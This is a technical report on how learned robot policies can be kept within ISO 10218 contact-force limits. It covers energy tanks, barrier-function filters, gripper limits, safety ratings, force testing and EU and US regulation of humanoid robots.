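A company also needs to record near misses and operating hours to learn how often such faults occur. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Adcock said Figure has well over a thousand robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff. If 1,000 robots each ran for eight hours a day, a fault that occurred once in 100,000 operating hours would happen about every 12 days. Most of those faults might hurt nobody, so a company that recorded only injuries would miss them.

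## Can a controller beneath the policy enforce the limits?

If a separate controller beneath the policy enforces the limits, engineers only have to show that the controller works for any command the policy might send. They don't have to show this again whenever developers retrain the policy.

A controller beneath the policy works best for limiting speed. It is less effective once the arm is pressing on someone, and it can't keep pressure within the standard's limits without information about what the robot is holding. The gripper also needs its own limits.

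### Speed and torque limits in commercial arms

Commercial arms already contain part of such a controller. Hartmann and colleagues list the safety functions in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers the arm itself. These functions include speed monitoring, software limits on where the arm may go, and limits on stopping time and distance. None of them depends on where a command came from, so they apply to learned policies as well as fixed programs.

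The standard distinguishes monitored speed from reduced speed, which is at most 250 mm/s. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, the standard's final draft treated any contact in reduced-speed mode as safe. The paper objects that heavy robots exceed the force limits at this speed and that the rule suits only blunt shapes.

Even a fairly light arm can exceed some of the limits. The table lists the first force peak, estimated with the two-mass formula, when a Franka arm without a gripper hits someone at 250 mm/s.

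| Body region | Peak if free to move (N) | Limit (N) | Peak if clamped (N) | Limit (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 107 | 65 | 161 | 65 |
| Skull and forehead | 152 | 130 | 228 | 130 |
| Hands and fingers | 50 | 280 | 161 | 140 |
| Lower legs | 139 | 260 | 144 | 130 |
| Chest | 87 | 280 | 93 | 140 |

The face limits for this arm are 0.10 m/s if the head is clamped and 0.15 m/s if it is free, so 0.25 m/s is about 1.7 to 2.5 times the limit. A single speed cap that protected every body region would have to be 0.10 m/s, or lower for a heavier arm or a sharp tool.

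A torque limit caps how hard a joint can turn, but the force at the point of contact also depends on how far that point is from the joint. A joint limited to 25 newton-metres can press with 31 N at a distance of 0.8 m, but with 125 N at 0.2 m, where a hand might get caught between two parts of the arm. The joint also has to hold up whatever the robot is carrying. A 3 kg object at 0.8 m takes about 24 newton-metres, nearly the whole limit, so the controller needs the object's weight to separate the torque used for lifting from the torque used for pushing.

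### Detecting a collision from joint torque

Many arms also detect collisions. The controller calculates the torque each joint should need for the current motion and compares it with the measured torque, or with an estimate from the motor current. If the difference passes a threshold, the arm stops or backs away.

Collision detection mostly reacts too late to reduce the first force peak. It is more useful for limiting how hard and how long the arm presses afterwards.

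The threshold is hard to choose for a robot that does many tasks. If a stiff drawer takes 60 N to open, the threshold has to be above 60 N or the robot will stop before the drawer opens, and that leaves less than 5 N of margin below the 65 N limit for the face. Errors in the estimated payload make this worse, because an extra kilogram missing from the estimate looks like a contact force of about 10 N.

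### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a running total in the controller's software. It starts with a set number of joules, and the controller subtracts the energy it uses to drive the arm. When the total reaches zero, the controller can't put any more energy into the motion.

*Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) places a tank beneath a policy trained by trial and error. At each step the controller multiplies the commanded force by the arm's speed to get the power $p$, then scales the command by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

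$$\gamma \le \min\left(\frac{P_{\max}}{p},\; \frac{E}{p\,\Delta t}\right)$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power limit, $E$ is the energy left in the tank and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. Suppose the policy commands 40 N while the arm moves at 0.25 m/s. The power would be 10 W, so a 5 W limit halves the force to 20 N.

The tank's starting energy is difficult to choose. In the two-mass model, a clamped hand can absorb only 0.13 J before the force reaches its limit, and a face only 0.03 J. Lifting a 300 g cup by 10 cm takes 0.29 J. A tank small enough to protect the hand could therefore run out before the robot lifts the cup, unless the controller refills it or accounts for gravity separately. A 5 J tank might be enough for the task, but that energy could compress a hand until the force reached about 870 N.

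Zanella and colleagues warn that a generously filled energy tank has no effect until it is nearly empty. The tank was originally designed to guarantee passivity, which roughly means that the robot can't generate unlimited energy and so stays stable when it touches something unfamiliar. They stress that a passive robot can still release a dangerous amount of energy in a short time. Newer designs therefore also limit power.

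A power limit also has a gap, because it doesn't limit the force on someone who is trapped. Once an arm has stopped against a hand, its power is zero however hard it pushes. In the formula above, $\gamma$ then returns to 1 as long as any energy is left in the tank, and the full commanded force reaches the hand.

*Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau, 2026) closes this gap by limiting the arm's kinetic energy together with the energy stored in the controller's virtual spring. A spring of stiffness $K$ that holds energy $E$ pushes with a force of $\sqrt{2KE}$. With a limit of 0.15 J, the steady force could be at most 17 N at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, or 30 N at 3,000 N/m. The controller softens the arm as its energy approaches the limit, and adds damping if someone pushes the arm quickly.

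Saqib and colleagues tested their energy-limiting controller on one arm of a TALOS humanoid. When a person pushed the real arm, its energy peaked at 0.17 J with an ordinary controller and stayed below the 0.15 J limit with the new one. However, the arm took 4.3 seconds to settle back into position with the new controller, instead of 1.5. The researchers acknowledge that an energy limit doesn't rule out puncture wounds, may restrict how much the robot can carry, and requires other software to choose the right value.

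### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A safety filter checks each command against a constraint and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the constraint. Many filters use a control barrier function, written $h$, which is positive while the robot is within its limit and zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

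In this formula, $\gamma$ is a constant that sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. For a speed limit, $h$ is $v_{\max} - v$, so the arm's acceleration can be at most $\gamma(v_{\max} - v)$. If the limit is 0.22 m/s, the arm is moving at 0.12 m/s and $\gamma$ is 10 per second, the filter allows an acceleration of up to 1 m/s². If the policy commands 3 m/s² at that speed, the filter sends 1 m/s² to the motors. Once the arm reaches 0.22 m/s, the filter allows no further acceleration.

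The filter in *ContactRL* (2025) keeps the kinetic energy of the arm's end below a limit by changing the commanded velocity to the nearest permitted value. It needs only a few calculations per step and no retraining of the policy. *ContactRL* argues that limiting kinetic energy also limits contact force. This is reasonable for the first impact if the developer knows how stiff the body part is. But an arm that has stopped against a trapped hand has no kinetic energy, so the filter would not reduce the force on the hand.

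### The ISO 10218 barrier-function study

The faster alternatives to standard speed and separation monitoring (SSM) that Parma and colleagues tested, whose task times appear in an earlier section, are filters of this kind. Their constraint is

$$h = d_{\min} - C$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance the person and robot would reach if the robot started an emergency stop now, and $C$ is a fixed allowance of 0.25 m. To predict $d_{\min}$, the controller assumes that the robot keeps its speed for a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while the person keeps their current acceleration.

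Including the person's acceleration in the prediction lets the robot work closer to someone who is slowing down. Suppose the robot and a person approach each other at 1.0 and 1.6 m/s. If the person's speed is constant, the two cover 1.23 m before the robot stops, so braking has to begin when they are 1.48 m apart. If the person is slowing at 2 m/s², they cover only 0.93 m, and braking can begin at 1.18 m. The risk is that the person speeds up again. The controller updates the prediction 500 times a second, and the fixed allowance has to cover any remaining error.

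The robot was a UR10e arm, hung from the ceiling in the real tests. One version of the filter makes the smallest change to the arm's acceleration and can push the arm off its path. The other can also slow the arm along its path and limits how far each joint may stray. Both completed far more laps than standard SSM, and the second stayed closer to the path.

| Mean path error | Smallest-change filter | Filter that can also slow the arm |
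|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3.8 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Real arm | 2.3 cm | 1.1 cm |

The limit on straying may have contributed little to the smaller errors. Parma and colleagues list it as 4.43 radians (about 254 degrees) for the first two joints, which would hardly restrict the arm, though they may have meant 4.43 degrees.

The study describes the result as a mathematical guarantee of safety, but its measurements show limits to that guarantee. In the fast approaches described earlier, $h$ became negative because the motors couldn't reverse the arm quickly enough. The software also missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of control cycles, about seven times an hour, and repeated the previous command each time. One repeat is probably harmless, but a long run of them would leave the arm unprotected.

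The underlying controller followed a preset pick-and-place path instead of a learned policy, and the constraint applied only to distance. The study therefore doesn't show whether a filter can keep a learned policy's contact forces within the limits.

### What filtering does to a learned policy

Pushing the arm off its path can take a learned policy outside its training data. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested this with policies that generate action chunks from random noise. For each of three simulated tasks, they trained a policy on 200 human demonstrations, then added a ball that moved around on the table.

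Their own filter slows the arm but keeps it on the path the policy chose. It turns each action chunk into a smooth timed motion and, up to 1,000 times a second, computes how the arm would stop from its next position. If that stop would be safe wherever the ball could move in the meantime, the arm continues. Otherwise, the arm carries out the last stop that passed the check. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm doesn't make its inputs unusual.

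| Controller | Average success over 100 runs per task |
|---|---|
| No safety filter | 91% |
| Control barrier function | 4% |
| Slowing along the path, no contact while moving | 69% |
| Slowing along the path, low-energy contact allowed | 72% |

The barrier function kept the robot safe but left it almost unable to do its tasks. Slowing along the path preserved most of the policy's ability, although success on the hardest task still fell from 74% to 38% or less. A version that Römer and colleagues marked "off", apparently the same system without its safety check, averaged 70%, so converting the chunks into smooth motions may have lowered success more than the braking did. The team also used the filter on a real arm that took blocks from a moving hand and fed a person with a fork, and they report success rates 37% better than with a reactive filter.

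Developers can also include the limit in training, so the policy learns to work within it. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) compares filtering a finished policy with training one to take an energy tank into account. It reports that its combined approach kept the tank's guarantee and used energy better while completing a task with long physical contact. The tank still has to operate after training, because training doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within the limit.

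If a task needs more force than the limit allows, no controller can both enforce the limit and let the task succeed. In the simulated stove task described earlier, 89 of 99 successful runs exceeded 140 N while pressing the button. A controller that held the arm below 140 N would have changed or stopped those 89 runs, and the policy might then have failed. An engineer could permit more force when nobody is within reach, but the controller would then need a reliable way to detect people.

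### What the controller needs to know

To let the robot move faster than the worst-case speed, the controller must determine which body part is near and whether the robot could clamp it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes SARA shield, a system that does this in every control cycle. It calculates everywhere each part of the person's body could be by the time the robot stops, assuming the person moves at up to 1.6 m/s. If the robot could touch a body part, the system determines whether the contact could be a clamp and checks that the arm's kinetic energy would be below the threshold for that part. If the check fails, the robot follows the last stopping motion that passed.

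This allows the robot to move faster when clamping is impossible, but it relies on accurate information about the person. The experiments used a motion-tracking system, and the safety proof assumes a known maximum for the system's error and delay. A home robot would have to get the same information from its own sensors, often with furniture blocking their view. SARA shield also limits only the initial impact, so a separate reaction has to handle any longer squeeze.

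Contact area may be the hardest to determine. Joint sensors can help estimate how heavy a held object is, but not whether it has a sharp edge. The screwdriver in the earlier example lowers the permitted force on a clamped hand from 140 N to 11 N and, at the same stiffness, the permitted energy from 0.13 J to less than 0.001 J. Limiting the robot at all times as if it held a screwdriver would make it too slow for most work, so something has to identify the object. Zanella and colleagues found no controllers that actively manage contact area.

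Even the standard's limits may be too high for sharp objects. *A General Safety Framework* cites tests on tissue samples in which edged contacts damaged clamped skin at loads the standard permits. A later study found that serious skin injuries required impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free to move.

### Skins that sense touch and proximity

A sensing skin could provide some of this information because it covers parts of the arm that a wrist sensor or camera misses. A touch sensor on the elbow can show where a contact is and how long it lasts, but it can't prevent the first force peak because it responds only after contact. A proximity sensor can give the controller time to slow the arm before contact.

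The Italian company Generative Bionics has announced a humanoid, Gene.01, with a skin that senses force, pressure, contact, proximity and temperature. Lrytas' *Pristatytas robotas su „oda“, galinčia užkirsti kelią nelaimei* (2026) reports the company's claim that the robot can detect a person before contact and slow down or change its motion. The robot also has a separate safety controller, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). These are the manufacturer's claims, and the company plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027 and a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030.

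A short-range proximity skin could make a slow arm safer, but a fast arm needs a longer range to brake in time. If the skin and controller respond in 50 milliseconds and the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s², the arm would have to detect a stationary face from just over 2 cm away to slow from 0.25 to 0.10 m/s before touching it. To slow to 0.10 m/s from 1.0 m/s, it would have to detect the face from about 25 cm away, or from farther if the person is moving closer.

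### The gripper needs its own limits

Limits on the arm don't stop a gripper from crushing a person's finger. When the gripper's two fingers squeeze something, they push in opposite directions and the forces cancel out inside the gripper. The arm's joints feel almost no extra torque, so collision detection doesn't trigger. The arm may also be standing still, within its speed and energy limits.

Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard covers grippers and other tools separately, with expanded requirements, a table of hazards and a new annex on their risks and design. A gripper that handles objects near people needs a force limit enforced in its own motor controller, where the policy can't change it.

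This limit could be low for many household objects. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, a two-fingered gripper can hold a full cup weighing 0.5 kg with about 5 N from each finger. Doubling that for safety gives 10 N, far less than the Franka hand's continuous force of 70 N. On the most sensitive part of a person's hand, 10 N stays within the pressure limit if the contact area is at least 0.05 cm². Heavy or slippery objects need more force, so the robot would need a second, higher setting and a reliable check that no person's fingers are in the way.

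The gripper also needs a safe response to a stop. Staying closed could keep a finger trapped, but opening could drop a kettle of boiling water. The safer choice depends on what is in the gripper, and the controller may not have that information.

### Why the controller has to be a rated safety function

A correctly designed filter may still fail because a sensor breaks, a computer freezes or a programmer makes a mistake. The standard therefore requires safety functions to reach a specified level of reliability. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the requirement now depends on the class of robot. Class I covers arms that weigh at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 N and move at no more than 250 mm/s. Their safety functions need performance level (PL) b or safety integrity level (SIL) 1. All other robots are in Class II and need PL d or SIL 2. The Franka arm's moving parts weigh about 11 kg, so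 it would be in Class II.

PL d means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Engineers usually demonstrate this with components of known reliability, duplicate channels that check each other, and software simple enough to test against a written specification. A speed limit suits this approach because the correct output for any measured speed is easy to define.

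A neural network that recognises faces or hands is much harder to rate. Nobody can fully specify what a hand looks like in every light and position, and two copies of the same network will make the same mistake on the same image. A developer relying on testing alone would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that the network fails dangerously less than once per million hours. That is just over a year for 1,000 robots working eight hours a day, and retraining the network would weaken the evidence.

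An unrated network can still be useful if it can only tighten the robot's limits. Suppose a rated controller caps the robot's speed at 0.10 m/s whenever a person could be within reach, and a network lowers the cap further when it recognises a screwdriver in the gripper. If the network misses the screwdriver, the extra protection is lost but the 0.10 m/s cap still applies. If a network could raise the cap to 0.37 m/s when it identifies a person's upper arm, mistaking a face for an arm could injure someone. That network would be part of the safety function and would need a rating.

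The same applies to software that sets the limits. The 2025 standard requires manufacturers to protect safety settings, for example with checksums that reveal a changed value. If a language model or the policy itself could raise the energy limit to finish a task, the controller would enforce the new limit, which might be too high to protect people.

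## How can compliance be tested when the motion is not fixed in advance?

Engineers test a force-limited robot by letting it strike or squeeze a measuring device in place of a person, and they measure only the contacts they expect to be worst. They can identify those contacts beforehand if the program is fixed, but a learned policy may take a different path and hold a different object on each run. Engineers can instead test the limits that the safety functions enforce, restrict where the robot works and what it holds, or run the policy thousands of times and count the violations.

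### Testing a robot that repeats a program

Clause 6.3.3 of ISO 10218-2:2025 requires integrators to measure the force and pressure of contacts, and Annex N describes the method. A companion document, ISO/PAS 5672:2023, gives more detail and two worked examples, a pick-and-place cell and a mobile picking robot.

The procedure in DGUV's guide has five steps:

1. List the foreseeable contacts. People reach into the work area on purpose or by reflex, lean in to watch, clear faults and grab at falling parts. The arm, tool or workpiece can also bump into someone.
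2. Choose the worst of these. If the path is well planned, a few may be enough.
3. Put the measuring device where the body part would be and run the robot into it.
4. Compare the force and pressure with the limits for that body region.
5. If either is too high, lower the robot's force and speed settings. If the pressure is still too high, change the design, for example with padding or larger contact surfaces.

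If a robot's program places a box on a shelf where someone might rest a hand, the engineer fixes the measuring device to the shelf, runs the program and compares the readings with the limits for a clamped hand.

The first two steps depend heavily on judgement. According to ISO's catalogue page, ISO/PAS 5672 explains how to measure a contact but not how to identify contact hazards. Some companies hire help for this. The Danish Technological Institute, for example, sends a specialist to the site to find the most critical collision and trapping points with the customer and measure them, as described in its *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots*.

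### The measuring device

*Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022) describes the usual design of these devices. A rubber or foam pad and a steel spring, placed one behind the other, imitate the give of a body part. A sensor records the force, and a film records how the pressure is distributed.

For each body region, DGUV specifies a spring with the stiffness listed earlier, such as 75 N/mm for the hand. The pads range from 7 mm of firm material to 21 mm of soft material. The sensor takes at least 1,000 readings a second, and a filter removes vibrations above about 100 Hz.

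In DGUV's experience, changing the spring alters the measured force only slightly, so engineers may use the 75 N/mm spring for all measurements if the robot cannot reach anyone's head or neck. The small difference is surprising because the two-mass model predicts 1.7 times as much force with a 75 N/mm spring as with a 25 N/mm one. The stiffer spring is the cautious choice in either case.

A free impact is harder to imitate, because a real hand would recoil. DGUV still fixes the measuring device in place to get repeatable results, and compares the highest reading with the limit. ISO/PAS 5672 allows either a device that can move or a fixed device whose reading is converted to the force on a free hand. The choice can decide whether a robot passes. If a Franka arm produces 400 N on a fixed device, the reading exceeds the 280 N limit, but the two-mass model converts it to about 125 N on a free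 hand, which is well under the limit.

### Identical motions, different readings

Force readings vary even when the robot repeats the same motion. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 impacts at 0.4 m/s, with an average force of 98 N and a spread of 44 N. The paper attributes the spread to differences in how squarely the robot hit the measuring device and when it received the stop command. It judges these forces safe because the average is below the 140 N clamping limit.

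An average below the limit doesn't show that, however. If the 44 N is a standard deviation and the forces followed a bell curve, about one impact in six exceeded 140 N. The device also had extra foam, and the researchers estimate the forces would be about 20% higher without it, which would raise the share to one in three. Some of those impacts might still pass, because the first peak is allowed to reach 280 N, but an engineer would have to check each one.

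The measuring device adds its own error. Zimmermann and colleagues compared three commercial models and found that their peak force readings differed by 5% on average. Other studies found much larger differences. *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reviews 68 publications and describes a comparison between laboratories in which certified devices measured very different forces for the same impact by a KUKA arm. It also reports that vibration of a device's moving parts can inflate a reading by up to 25%.

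### Why the worst case is hard to find for a learned policy

Under the 2025 standard, an integrator validates the whole application, including the task program. A learned policy has no task program that the integrator can read to find the worst contact.

*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) describes tests in which a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa struck a measuring device at various points in their workspaces. The collision force depended on the arm's speed, the distance from its base and the height of the impact. If a policy reaches for a cup on a higher shelf, the arm could therefore hit someone harder at the same speed.

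Suppose an engineer tests a robot that hands cups across a table, and a user later asks it for the scissors in the drawer. The arm takes a new posture, the object is sharper, and a hand could get caught between the gripper and the drawer. The original tests included none of these conditions, even though the software has not changed.

DGUV calls for new measurements after a program change, because the loads on the body may have changed. If a written instruction counts as a program, every new instruction would need a new test. Retraining the policy could also change the robot's path for instructions that engineers have already tested.

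### Testing the enforced limits

DGUV's guide predates today's learned policies, but it contains a rule that helps when the motion is not fixed in advance. During a measurement, engineers may rely only on limits that are safety functions. They must switch off any other limit on force or speed, or else assume the highest force, speed and range that the robot can reach. Under this rule, engineers can't rely on a policy's tendency to move gently, and they don't need to know how it usually moves.

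Testers can replace the policy with a program that drives the arm into the measuring device at the speed cap, with the highest stiffness the software allows. The program sets a target far beyond the device so that the arm keeps pushing. If the safety controller keeps the force within the limits, a policy under the same controller should not be able to exert more force at that point.

The engineer still has to find the worst points. A grid with 20 cm spacing over a space of 1 m by 1 m by 0.6 m has 144 points. Testing three directions at each point, with three repetitions per direction, would take 1,296 collisions, or more than 21 hours at one a minute. Researchers can reduce the number of collisions by fitting a force map to a few measured points and using it to predict the rest.

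Simulation can also help choose the points. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), simulated people search for behaviour that leads to a dangerous contact. But Hartmann and colleagues write in their review that the 2025 standard explicitly forbids replacing the physical measurements with simulation.

The drawback of this approach is lower speed, because the robot has to pass the test at its speed cap everywhere, even where the policy would have slowed down.

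### Restricting the workspace and the objects

Engineers can raise the cap if they rule out the worst contacts. DGUV recommends monitored position limits that keep the robot away from heads and necks. It considers large, heavy or angular workpieces unsuitable for this kind of robot. An integrator can also remove places where the robot could trap someone. ISO 13854, a standard on crushing hazards, sets a minimum gap of 100 mm for a hand.

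The objects need limits as well, because the measured pressure applies only to the shapes the engineer tested. If a robot handles 12 known parts, an engineer can measure the sharpest and the heaviest. The 2025 standard also requires the instruction handbook to state contact areas and effective masses, according to Hartmann and colleagues' comparison of the two editions. An integrator can't provide these values for a robot that picks up whatever a user names.

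A position limit also doesn't stop the robot from picking up a screwdriver that somebody left inside the permitted space. A factory can control what is on the bench, but this would be much harder in a home.

### Sampling the policy

Developers can also run the policy many times and count how often it exceeds a limit. Suppose it does so in a fraction $p$ of trials. The chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level:

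$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a policy completes n independent trials without a violation, the upper 95% confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. A developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

| Trials, all without a violation | Highest plausible violation rate | At 20 handovers a day, one violation every |
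|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | day |
| 300 | 1% | 5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 500 days |

At one trial a minute, 30,000 trials would take three weeks of continuous operation. A single violation would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Even a violation rate of one in 10,000 could be too high for a large fleet, because 1,000 robots each making 20 handovers a day would break a limit twice a day on average.

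Staging contacts deliberately can reduce the amount of testing needed. If a robot touches someone in at most 1% of handovers, and at most 1% of those contacts exceed a limit, then at most one handover in 10,000 involves a contact over the limit. The developer can show the second figure with only 300 contacts against a measuring device, provided none exceeds the limit. However, the developer also needs good evidence for the first figure, and the 300 contacts have to resemble those that happen to people.

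The formula holds only if the trials are independent and match the conditions of use. A developer could run 3,000 trials in each of 10 kitchens and still know little about an eleventh. Even if the policy is safe in all 10, up to 26% of similar kitchens could contain something that makes it press too hard.

The trials also apply only to the policy version that the developer tested, so monthly updates require another 30,000 trials every month.

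| Change | If engineers tested the enforced limits with known objects | If developers sampled the policy |
|---|---|---|
| New policy version | Check that the safety settings are unchanged | Start again |
| Faster playback, same speed cap | No new measurement | Start again |
| New instruction for a known object | No new measurement unless it creates a new trapping point | Start again, unless the sample included such instructions |
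| Sharper or heavier object | Measure again | Start again |
| New gripper | Measure again | Start again |

Testing a sample of motions is useful for finding faults and estimating how often the safety controller has to intervene. It is a poor substitute for an enforced limit, because it only estimates how many violations will occur and does not prevent them.

### European law from January 2027

The EU listed both parts of the 2025 standard under its Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Companies that follow a listed standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, and the standard would normally need a new listing under the Regulation to give the same presumption.

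According to a summary by the European Parliament, the Regulation requires an independent body to assess six categories of product. Two of them concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning that ensures a safety function. One covers separate safety components, and the other covers machines with such systems built in.

A learned policy that only moves cups probably falls outside these categories if a conventional controller enforces the limits. A network that can raise the speed cap is part of a safety function, so it could fall inside them. It is less clear whether a network counts as self-evolving if it stops learning before delivery. Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term, and argues that it covers more than many technologists would expect.

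The Regulation, as adopted in 2023, also prohibits a self-evolving control system from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. This rule favours restricting the workspace and would be hard to reconcile with a robot that accepts any instruction.

Anyone who makes a digital change that the manufacturer did not plan takes on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard that calls for new protective measures. A factory that retrains a policy on its own data could take on these duties.

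Much of the EU's AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the Act's high-risk rules in May 2026. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation instead.

### The American version

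A3, the American robotics trade association, confirms that the American standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts both parts of ISO 10218. American integrators who follow the standard therefore face the same problem of finding the worst contact. The two parts were approved on 21 August 2025, and The Robot Report dates the complete edition to 29 October. American experts developed the standard's third part, according to ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2025).

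### Standards for balancing and humanoid robots

No published ISO standard specifically covers humanoids that walk around a factory. The closest is ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for self-balancing industrial robots.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft, June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-2 | Installing those robots in a workplace | Planned |
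| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots | Working draft |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots | Final approval stage, September 2026 |

ISO had begun consulting its committee on the draft of ISO 25785-1 by June. A project to adopt it in Europe began in January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a page from the German standards body DIN. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a component supplier in the working group, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025. If the group keeps to that timeline, the standard will arrive about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect.

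Part 1 covers the robot, but contact tests depend mostly on the workplace, which ISO has left for Part 2. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator. The standard could therefore cover a humanoid when it walks by itself but not when a person steers it remotely.

ISO's separate draft for industrial mobile robots excludes balancing machines. Manufacturers of home robots could use the measuring methods in ISO/PAS 5672. ISO wrote the document for professional use but allows this.

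### Are the existing standards enough?

People in the industry disagree more about what should fill the gaps in humanoid standards than about whether those gaps exist. Agility Robotics' chief executive, Peggy Johnson, wants voluntary, industry-led standards that build on work at ISO and the American bodies NIST and ASTM, rather than binding rules. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which reports this position, notes that Agility has a commercial interest in it. It also concludes that European law is moving faster than the technical standards manufacturers need to show compliance.

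Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to work without fences within 18 months but thinks the standards for this are nowhere near ready (*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). Koetsier also argues that a polished demonstration does not show how a robot will behave in rare and messy situations. According to Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares data for training AI, a robot maker earns trust by showing that its robots keep learning from failures. Such learning would help improve a policy, but each round also produces a new version, and test results from the old one may no longer apply.

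Hartmann and colleagues call the 2025 standard highly conservative because it requires physical measurements, and they want research into simulations that could eventually replace many of these measurements. Such simulations would help most with learned policies, which can produce far more contacts than anyone could measure. But they would first have to predict real contact forces reliably, and the measurements researchers would use to check them still vary between devices.

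Ståhl and Romani, European trade union leaders, object to leaving the matter to standards because a standard cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They want responsibility to stay with the companies that design, make and deploy such machines, not with the worker driving one.
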